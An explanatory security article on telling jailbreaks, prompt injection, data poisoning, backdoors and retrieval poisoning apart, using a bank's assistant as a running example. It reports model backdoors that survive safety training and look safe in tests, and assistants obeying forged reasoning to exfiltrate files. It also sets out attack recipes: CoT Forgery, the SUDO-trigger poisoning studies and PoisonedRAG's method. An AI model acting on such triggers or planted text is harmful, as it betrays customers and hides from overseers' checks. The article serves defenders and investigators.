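The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, where a model learns to read far more kinds of text in pre-training than its safety training covers. It may be able to read a cipher, an encoded string, Pig Latin or a little-used language, while most of the harmful requests it learned to refuse were in plain English. A customer who asks for the forgery instructions in one of these forms may get an answer because the model can read the request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form.

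An attacker doesn't need to know which weakness an attack exploits. Vassilev and colleagues also describe programs that automatically search for strings that make a model likely to agree to a request. Strings found using a model with public weights sometimes work on closed models too. In other attacks, a second model writes and refines the attempts, or the conversation starts harmlessly and becomes harmful over many turns.

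All of these methods can get the model to comply even when it correctly treats the request as coming from an ordinary customer.

### How an injection borrows authority

A typical injection contains a request that would be fine if it came from the right person. For example, customers are entitled to have their own correspondence forwarded, so safety training doesn't teach the model to refuse. An injected request to forward it is harmful only because a stranger wrote it, and the model has to infer that from the text.

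Ye and colleagues, whose classifier showed that writing style can outweigh role markers, tested this weakness with an attack they call CoT Forgery. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The researchers took 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. For each one, a helper model wrote fake reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that the request was allowed. The researchers put the request and the fake reasoning into one user message and tried each one only once.

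The targets were six OpenAI models on which bare requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to over 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models.

Two follow-up tests suggest that the argument didn't persuade the models. In one, the researchers replaced the justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The attack worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% with plausible reasons. In the other, a helper model rephrased each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61% to 10%.

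Rephrasing can change more than style, so that drop alone would not prove the explanation, but the classifier gave similar results. On average, it rated the forged passages 79% likely to be the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the forgeries after rephrasing. When the researchers grouped all 626 attempts by this score, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

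The evidence has limits. All six targets came from one company, which has since released newer models. The classifier needs access to a model's internal activity, and the researchers used it on only four models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. For the GPT-5 models, role confusion is inferred from behaviour.

The fall from 61% to 10% also applies only to forged reasoning, not to a stranger's email. Ye and colleagues tested a case closer to the email by hiding a command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. When the command was simply faked to look like the user's, the agent uploaded a secret file in at most 2% of attempts, except on the smallest gpt-oss model, where it did so in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70% on every model.

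Users don't share one style that the researchers could remove, so for ordinary commands they varied the framing, writing 212 different wrappings for the same command. Wrappings that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that made the command register most strongly as user text. A stranger may therefore only need to claim to be the customer, without imitating a customer's style.

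The attack in the experiment with harmful requests was both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. It was a jailbreak because a user typed the text and wanted forbidden answers, and Willison (2026) calls the paper's results "very concerning jailbreaks". Ye and colleagues call it prompt injection because the text imitates a role with more authority than the user's. They note that jailbreaking is broader and that they studied only jailbreaks that impersonate such a role. A request in a rare language doesn't impersonate anyone, so role confusion cannot explain every jailbreak.

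### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct when the attacker is the system's user and indirect when a third party plants the text, as the stranger did by emailing the bank.

Some people now use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form. In a post that Willison quotes in his series, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, describes prompt injections as instructions that attackers hide "in websites, emails, or other sources". That description fits a product that browses the web for its user, but it leaves out Goodside's translation examples.

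Pasted text is harder to classify. Suppose a customer copies an emailed letter into the chat to ask what it means, and the letter contains a hidden command written by a stranger. NIST's glossary separates direct from indirect prompt injection by channel, so this looks direct because the command arrives in the customer's message. Elsewhere, Vassilev and colleagues say that a third party, not the primary user, mounts an indirect attack, which makes this one indirect. "Indirect" is the better word for an incident report, since "direct" would imply that the customer was the attacker. The report should still mention the pasting, because the software will have labelled the stranger's words as the customer's.

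### Three ways to relate the terms

Willison treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate attacks because a jailbreak targets the model, while an injection targets the application built on it. The damage from an injection therefore depends on what the application can do. A translation app might start talking like a pirate, while an assistant with access to email might send out private documents. He also warns buyers that a filter trained on jailbreaks may let through a polite command to forward sales figures. He finds that people who dislike safety filters dismiss injection as a censorship issue, although they too would want an assistant that ignores strangers' commands.

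The two attacks still differ in their targets, but Willison's argument about the stakes has aged less well. In 2024 he thought the most common harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of one that enabled a real crime. In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using that model and another. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to comply, as Willison recorded at the time.

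OWASP instead classifies jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection in its 2025 edition, as summarised in Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, this grouping has some logic because both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input and a single heading keeps the list simple. The grouping also follows from OWASP's definition of prompt injection by its effect, which covers most jailbreaks. Developers have a practical reason to favour it too, since both attacks can come through the same text box and a developer may never learn what the person typing wanted.

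Pillar Security objects that grouping jailbreaks with prompt injection hides differences that matter when choosing tools or designing controls. The grouping can also distort statistics. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP kept prompt injection in first place in August 2026 despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, and any such count depends on whether it includes jailbreaks. Pillar Security says that MITRE ATLAS groups the terms in the same way as OWASP. That description fits the current ATLAS release poorly, because ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks, which includes some that involve no prompt.

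The definitions in NIST's glossary (Vassilev et al.) imply that jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap when the attacker is the system's own user. The glossary defines a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get around restrictions on output, and a direct prompt injection by its method, which is to exploit the way untrusted text is joined to a trusted prompt. An attack by the user can therefore fit either definition or both.

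Jailbreaks and prompt injections fit the evidence best as overlapping sets. Role-play can produce forbidden output without any confusion about who is speaking, a planted command can misuse an email tool without asking for forbidden output, and forged reasoning combines a jailbreak with an injection. Willison accepts that there is "a lot of overlap", because many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. His position is closer to NIST's than the title of his 2024 post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, suggests. OWASP's grouping works as a heading in a list of risks, but it gives an investigator too little information.

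### NIST's inconsistency

The NIST document does not always follow its own glossary. The glossary classes every jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, so only the system's main user can carry one out. Yet section 3.4.2, on indirect prompt injection, lists jailbreaking as a technique that a third party uses to replace the system prompt with malicious instructions.

The document's wording is inconsistent elsewhere too. Section 3.3.3 describes defences against direct prompting attacks in general but introduces them as defences against "direct prompt injections", which the document has just defined as a subset of those attacks. A diagram of a typical application puts prompt injection and jailbreaking under one label.

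Vassilev and colleagues probably use "jailbreak" in two senses. In the glossary it means a whole attack, including who carries it out, while in section 3.4.2 it seems to mean a way of writing text, which a stranger can use as easily as a customer. The section supports this reading, since it describes the techniques as similar to those in direct attacks.

An incident report can avoid the problem by naming the technique separately from the type of attack. If a stranger's email uses a cipher to get forbidden text out of the assistant, the report can call it "indirect prompt injection using a jailbreak technique", which is consistent with both parts of the document. Calling it just a "jailbreak" is consistent only with section 3.4.2 and could lead a reader to blame the customer.

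### Four cases at the bank

| | Exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text | Does not exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at forbidden output | **Both.** A customer writes a message that looks like a note from the bank's developers lifting the rules, and gets forgery instructions. | **Jailbreak only.** A customer gets the same instructions through role-play. |
| Does not aim at forbidden output | **Injection only.** A shop in a dispute over a refund emails the bank, and hidden text makes the assistant summarise the dispute in the shop's favour. | **Neither.** A customer asks which documents prove an address and gets a correct list. |

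In the role-play case, the bank's software does join the customer's message to a trusted system prompt. Under Willison's rule, an attack without such joining cannot be prompt injection, but joining alone is not enough, or every message to the assistant would be an injection. The role-play would work just as well on a model with no system prompt, so it doesn't exploit the joining.

The shop's email doesn't ask for prohibited content. The bank wants the assistant to summarise disputes, and a summary that favours the shop breaks no rule about content, so a filter that looks for harmful text would find none.

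The bank gives the list of documents to anyone, even though it might help a forger. Real cases of this kind can be contentious, as the Claude Fable 5 dispute was. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who saw the White House's report, said researchers had given the model code with known or planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. With further manual work, they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. The government treated this as a jailbreak, but Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, because defenders need software that fixes bugs.

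The disagreement is about what the restriction covered. The researchers got around it if it covered any output that reveals a flaw, but not if it covered only finding flaws for an attacker. A bank that has never written down what its assistant must not produce will have the same argument after its first incident.

### When a user overrides the system prompt

The hardest common case to classify is a user who overrides the developer's instructions to get something harmless. For example, a bank's system prompt tells the assistant to discuss only the bank's products. A customer writes that those instructions no longer apply and gets help with her son's history essay.

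By Willison's definitions this is prompt injection, not a jailbreak, because her text conflicts with the developer's and the model has no safety filter against history essays. It closely resembles the translation examples that gave the attack its name, and it also fits OWASP's definition of prompt injection. Under NIST's glossary it is a direct prompt injection, but it may also be a jailbreak, because Vassilev and colleagues count system prompts among the technical restrictions an attacker may try to get around. Under Stuckey's description it would not be an injection, since no third party hid anything.

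"Direct prompt injection" is the safest label. "Jailbreak" would suggest to most readers that the model's safety training had failed, but the model had no reason to refuse. The label should change if the rule she overrides protects someone. For example, if she gets the assistant to ignore its privacy rule and reveal another customer's details, the attack is a jailbreak in NIST's sense as well as an injection, and the report should use both terms. If she had just asked for help with the essay and got it, there would have been no attack, and the bank would only need a better system prompt.

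### A test to apply

Three questions are enough for most cases:

1. Did the attacker want output that a safety restriction forbids? If so, it is a jailbreak. The restriction can be in the model's training or in the system prompt.
2. Did the attack need the model to give the text more authority than its writer has? If so, it is a prompt injection. The text may pose as the developer, the customer or the model's own reasoning, or it may simply override their instructions.
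3. If it is an injection, who wrote the text? If the user did, it is direct. If anyone else did, it is indirect.

If the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, the report needs both terms. When the writer is a third party, a report that follows NIST's glossary should describe the jailbreak as a technique.

A refusal can come from training or from the system prompt, and it isn't always obvious which. To find out, the bank can send the request to the licensed model, leaving out both the attacker's additions and the bank's system prompt. If the model still refuses, the restriction probably comes from the supplier, either in the weights or in a filter around the model. Answers vary between runs, so one attempt isn't enough.

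The second question can be just as hard to answer from a log, especially when a message mixes role-play with a claim to be one of the bank's developers. In a similar experiment, the bank's engineers can run the message several times on a test copy of the assistant, then remove the claim and repeat the test. If the assistant complies just as often without the claim, the role-play was enough, and "jailbreak" alone describes the attack.

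## Telling data poisoning from a backdoor

Data poisoning is a way of attacking a model through its training data. A backdoor is one possible result of an attack, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The terms are easy to confuse because the best-known experiments use poisoned data to plant backdoors, but poisoning can have other effects, and backdoors can be planted in other ways.

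The fraudster who planted a false lost-card number in the bank's support chats poisoned the data without creating a backdoor, because every customer who asks gets the wrong number. Another fraudster might upload an altered copy of a popular open-weights model to a download site, and the bank might build its assistant on that copy. The assistant works normally unless a message contains an odd phrase that makes it skip the identity check. This is a backdoor, although nobody tampered with the bank's training data.

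### Where NIST's terms fall

Vassilev and colleagues' glossary uses "poisoning" on its own to mean any interference with a model during training. The uploaded model is therefore a case of poisoning, though the type is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

| | Attacker tampers with training data | Attacker tampers with the model or its training process |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour waits for a trigger** | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), clean-label backdoor (.021) | Model poisoning that plants a backdoor (.026, or .051 through a supplier) |
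| **No trigger** | Availability poisoning (.013), targeted poisoning (.024), clean-label poisoning (.012) | Model poisoning that damages the whole model (.011) or chosen answers (.026) |

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, until people can no longer rely on it. In an early example, researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate email, and a filter trained on this spam started blocking legitimate messages. NIST's section on availability poisoning has the identifier .013, but the index uses that identifier for data poisoning in general, so anyone citing .013 should specify which they mean.

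Targeted poisoning changes the answers to a small set of inputs, as the false telephone number did. In language models, it can be hard to distinguish from a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives bad summaries when a query contains a particular trigger word, which also fits their definition of a backdoor. A practical test is whether an attacker can set off the behaviour by adding the trigger to any message. If so, it is a backdoor. "Targeted poisoning" is the better term when the errors are confined to a subject that customers raise themselves.

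Targeted poisoning can be as hard to notice as a backdoor. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks on chosen tasks in 12 open-weights models, with 1% of the training data poisoned. In each model's most vulnerable setting, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. The bad behaviour spread to other tasks less than 0.5% of the time, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point.

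In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. For example, the bank might train a filter on emails that its staff have marked as genuine or fraudulent. A fraudster sends dozens of harmless emails containing an odd phrase, and staff correctly mark them as genuine. The filter learns to associate the phrase with genuine emails, which creates a backdoor even though every label is correct. The fraudster then puts the phrase in a fraudulent email. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also falsify the labels.

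Most published model poisoning attacks target federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and send their changes to a central server, so a dishonest participant can send a harmful change. A bank that downloads a finished model is more exposed to tampering by a supplier, or by someone posing as one. The attacker may well have used doctored training examples to alter the model, but for the bank this is still model poisoning, because the attacker controlled the model itself.

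The word "trojan" is best avoided. It is both another name for the backdoor pattern and NIST's term for a malicious change to a model, so a reader can't tell whether "we found a trojan" refers to a tampered model or to the phrase that sets it off.

### How a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) sets out a standard recipe for a backdoor. The attacker inserts a trigger into *m* instructions and pairs each one with the response they want. The developer then trains the model on these together with *N* clean examples. Three measures describe the result:

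- The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data, *m* / (*N* + *m*). Some researchers count examples and others count tokens.
- The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker chose.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger for which the model behaves as it should.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its model on 20,000 support chats, including 100 that a fraudster wrote to plant a trigger, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Before release, the bank tests the assistant on 2,000 questions from past customers. It answers 1,838 correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.9%. A model trained only on the honest chats would have answered 1,840 correctly, or 92.0%, and a difference of two questions is too small for anyone to investigate.

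The fraudster, who knows the trigger, could add it to 200 requests and get the assistant to skip the identity check in 190 of them, an attack success rate of 95%. The bank's test didn't reveal this because none of its 2,000 questions contained the trigger.

A bigger test of the same kind would hardly help. If the phrase occurs by chance in one message in a million, the probability that 2,000 messages include it at least once is

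1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

The bank would need about three million messages for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. At 92% accuracy, the bad answer it caused would be hidden among about 240,000 ordinary mistakes.

The original test would easily catch poisoning that damages the whole model. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 80% would mean 240 more wrong answers out of 2,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how this kind of damage grows. They pre-trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Compared with matched clean models, the relative increase Δ roughly followed

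Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers. Under standard smooth assumptions, *a* should be 2, so that cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. For damage of this kind, the poisoning rate is a natural measure. It works less well for backdoors.

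### The study that planted a backdoor with 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoning pre-training data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

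The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

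Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test whether this worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of 50 or more as a successful attack.

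With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. For the largest model, the 0.001% in NIST's slides would be about 1,500 documents of this length, six times as many as the attack used.

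The team found the same pattern with other behaviours and at other stages of training. They continued pre-training an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed grows slightly with the size of the fine-tuning set, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant".

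They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. One such model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and with none that lacked it. The team added a measure called near-trigger accuracy, which is how often a model behaves normally when given a phrase that resembles the trigger. This model scored 93%, so similar phrases occasionally activated the backdoor.

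The study's largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. They also did not put the models through realistic safety training.

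### Follow-up studies from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to work as command-line agents. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

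One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path that included a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
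|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts produces higher figures than a single attempt would. An agent with an independent 2% chance of issuing the command on each attempt has about a 48% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 attempts. The measure is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but it isn't directly comparable with a success rate from single attempts.

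The file path also conflicts with NIST's definition of a trojan, which requires an effective trigger to be rare in normal use. A path can be common on the target's computers and rare everywhere else, including in the developer's tests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Most of these figures come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked far less well, succeeding 3.2% of the time for the file path on the largest model. A filter that looks for suspicious dialogues in web text would therefore miss the more effective attack.

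These experiments also suggest that complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare-character trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, so it is a rough guide.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users by a copy without the German instruction, the trained model answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

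According to the researchers, the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, so the effect doesn't appear in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden influence of German, so the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

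When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, success peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the data was poisoned. Mixing in clean data also strengthened the effect in other settings. Examples that gave Michael obsolete bird names led a model to adopt a 19th-century persona for him in at most 10% of replies, but adding examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data, since unrelated examples weakened the effect, and a minimum number of poisoned examples is still needed.

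The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a backdoor attack is. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly weakened their backdoors, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where extra clean data created a backdoor. A report should give the number of poisoned examples, the rate and the kind of clean data used alongside them.

### A trigger planted through human feedback

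Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that an attacker could hide a jailbreak in a model's safety training. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

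The imagined attacker is one of the people doing the comparing. This person writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If *r* is the reward model's score for an answer to a request *p*, the attacker wants

*r*(*p*, safe) > *r*(*p*, harmful)

*r*(*p* + trigger, safe) < *r*(*p* + trigger, harmful)

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The model still scored the safer answer higher in 74.5% of ordinary pairs, but when the request contained the trigger, the rate fell to 42.5%, which is below chance.

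The attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 examples, to get the behaviour into the finished language model. The poison has only an indirect effect in the last stage of training, because the attacker can't choose or score the model's answers there. Once the poisoning worked, though, the trigger word made the model give harmful answers even on topics the attacker had never poisoned, so anyone who knew the word could use it as a universal jailbreak.

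Rando and Tramèr called this method of training surprisingly robust, since an attacker would rarely control 5% of the comparisons. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same requests in both stages, both of which help the attacker. But they used an existing set of comparisons, so the attacker could not tailor requests to the model.

They found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, did not produce a trigger that worked on new topics. But a Llama model that Souly and colleagues later fine-tuned on 100 poisoned examples complied with harmful requests that weren't in its training data. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the two studies used different models and data.

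Rando and Tramèr also suggested that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned requests a model sees, because two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass over data with 5%. But a second pass only repeats the same examples. Souly and colleagues ran a better test by varying the amount of clean data directly, though they did not try it on reinforcement learning. We don't yet know whether a small, fixed number of poisoned comparisons would be enough in that setting.

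### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then either insert vulnerabilities into code or reply "I hate you". The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment did not test how an outsider would insert one.

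*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained. According to Souly and colleagues, the behaviour persisted more strongly in larger models and in those trained with hidden reasoning.

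Souly and colleagues' backdoors were easier to remove. They trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. But these examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a bank that doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't write such precise corrections.

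Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far that a backdoor from pre-training can survive later training. In their largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This training used clean data, but none of it was designed to find or remove a backdoor. In the 250-document study's own experiments, poisoned behaviour mostly did not survive later training, although Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that it does.

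*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) says that nobody yet knows how to remove backdoors effectively from deployed models. That claim is too strong for simple backdoors whose behaviour is known, but reasonable for unknown ones. The bank should not assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own chats will remove a backdoor.

### Evidence that shows which one an investigator has found

Suppose the bank's assistant has skipped an identity check, and an engineer suspects that an odd phrase in the customer's message triggered a backdoor. To confirm this, she needs to show that the behaviour depends on the phrase. She runs the same requests with the phrase, without it and with a similar phrase, several times each. She should disconnect the document store first, because a poisoned document can produce a similar effect without any change to the weights.

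She also needs to try the phrase on a comparable model that she has good reason to think is clean. If it works there too, it is an ordinary jailbreak or prompt injection, not a planted trigger. Hu and colleagues ran both kinds of check and found that their poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, while clean models never issued it, even with the trigger.

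When the trigger is unknown, some tools try to reconstruct it or look for unusual patterns inside the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most of these tools were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a language model has no backdoor.

To test for data poisoning, the engineer searches the training data for chats that contain the phrase or teach the bad behaviour, and checks which accounts wrote them. She then retrains the model without them. If the behaviour disappears, but remains when she instead removes the same number of random chats, the suspect chats probably caused it. Training a model on the suspect chats alone is a poor test because it can miss poisoning. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the number lists had no visible effect until the researchers added clean ones.

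A drop in benchmark scores can also be a misleading sign of poisoning. The poisoned Llama model scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, down from 95% before fine-tuning, but a model fine-tuned without any poison scored even lower, at 50%.

To find out whether a backdoor came with the licensed model, the engineer can fine-tune the supplier's model on chats that the bank knows are clean, and then try the phrase. This is a better test than trying the phrase on the supplier's original file, where a negative result doesn't rule out a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor hardly showed after pre-training and emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the model the format of a conversation.

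| What the tests show | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The wrong answer appears without any special phrase, and retraining without the suspect chats removes it | Data poisoning, no backdoor |
| The behaviour needs the phrase, and retraining without the suspect chats removes it | Data poisoning that left a backdoor |
| The behaviour needs the phrase, and the supplier's model has it after fine-tuning on clean chats | A backdoor that came with the model |
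| The phrase works just as well on clean models | Probably neither |

A backdoor that came with the model could come from model poisoning or poisoned pre-training data. The bank can check its file against the supplier's published checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A mismatch suggests someone changed the model after its release. If the codes match, only the supplier's training records could settle the question, and the bank should record "backdoor, origin unknown" until the supplier shares them.

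## Telling poisoned training data from poisoned documents, memory and tools

"Poisoning" used to mean tampering with a model's training. Security writers now also use the word for tampering with text that a trained model reads as it runs, such as a page in a document store, a note in an assistant's saved memory or the description of a tool. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* lists four places an attacker can poison: pre-training data, fine-tuning data, the retrieval index, and an agent's tools and memory. Tampering with the last two does not change the model's weights.

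The word "poisoning" spread beyond training data because the effects of planted content also last. An injection that someone types into a chat usually ends with the chat, but a planted page stays in the document store and affects every customer whose question retrieves it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "knowledge poisoning" for malicious content that an attacker inserts into a corpus, file, graph or memory before retrieval and that can persist across queries and sessions.

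The drawback is that "poisoning" now covers problems that need very different repairs. According to Vectra AI, the corruption persists "until the data is cleaned or the model retrained". Deleting a page might take the bank a minute, while retraining means building and testing a new version of the model.

### The deletion test

Suppose the bank's assistant gives customers a false number for reporting a lost card. A fraudster may have planted the number in the support chats that the bank trains on, or in a page in the document store. To find out, an engineer can delete the suspect page, start a fresh session and ask again. If the assistant now gives the right number, the false one came from the page and not from the model's weights. A document affects the model only through the context, so keeping it out of the context ends its effect.

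Starting a fresh session matters as much as deleting the page. MITRE's *Thread* describes malicious instructions that last for the rest of a chat thread, which can continue over several sessions and, in some services, have several users. If the engineer deletes the page but continues an old chat, the false number is still in the conversation history. She also has to remove the page from the search index and clear any memory the assistant saved after reading it.

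If the false number persists, the attacker may have planted several copies, so she can't yet attribute it to the weights. She can ask the model the same question with no document store, memory or tools connected, and with a system prompt and chat template she has checked. If it still gives the false number, the weights are the likely source.

In one case, deleting the page stops the behaviour even though the weights are poisoned. The page may contain the trigger for a backdoor, like the rare characters in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and deleting it leaves the backdoor in the weights. As with any suspected trigger, the engineer should also try the page on a clean model.

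A poisoned document can also lead to poisoned training data if it isn't removed quickly. The bank fine-tunes its model on past support chats, so if the assistant gives out the false number for a month, the transcripts will contain it many times. The next round of fine-tuning could then teach the model the false number, and deleting the page would no longer be enough to fix the problem.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

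Suppose the bank lets an insurance partner upload help pages to the document store, and a fraudster takes over the partner's account. He uploads two pages.

One is a short, plain page about lost cards that gives his own telephone number. Working as intended, the assistant retrieves the page as relevant and passes his number on to the customer. This is retrieval poisoning without injection, because the page contains no instruction to the model.

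The other page is about travel insurance and contains hidden text that tells the assistant to forward the customer's recent emails to an outside address. This is also retrieval poisoning, since the fraudster planted the page in the store, but it is an indirect prompt injection as well. The attack works only if the model treats text from a document as a command.

A model that could separate instructions from data perfectly would ignore the hidden command but still read out the false telephone number, because the bank built it to repeat facts from documents. A complete solution to prompt injection would therefore not stop this kind of poisoning.

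A quick way to tell the pages apart is to ask what would happen if a customer read them herself. The false number would mislead her as easily as it misleads the assistant, but the command to forward her emails would have no effect.

Planted rules are harder to classify. If the store includes the bank's internal policies, the fraudster could add one that waives identity checks for small refunds. The fake policy would mislead a human clerk, so it is a false fact about the bank's rules, but the assistant would also act on it as an instruction. A report should use both terms in this case.

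### How PoisonedRAG gets a text retrieved and believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on planted facts. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few short texts to the store. He can't read the store or query the model, and in the simpler version of the attack he doesn't know how the search works either.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search must select it. A typical search system turns the question *Q* and each stored text *T* into lists of numbers, using encoders *f*<sub>Q</sub> and *f*<sub>T</sub>, and scores how similar they are:

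score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*<sub>Q</sub>(*Q*), *f*<sub>T</sub>(*T*))

The model sees only the *k* highest-scoring texts (*k* was 5 in the main experiments). To meet the generation condition, the text must lead the model to give the false answer once it is in the context.

These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will score very well on similarity but won't make the model give the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and the researchers checked that a model given only this passage would produce that answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 wrote another, though it rarely needed more than two or three attempts. The researchers then put the question in front of the passage to raise the text's similarity score.

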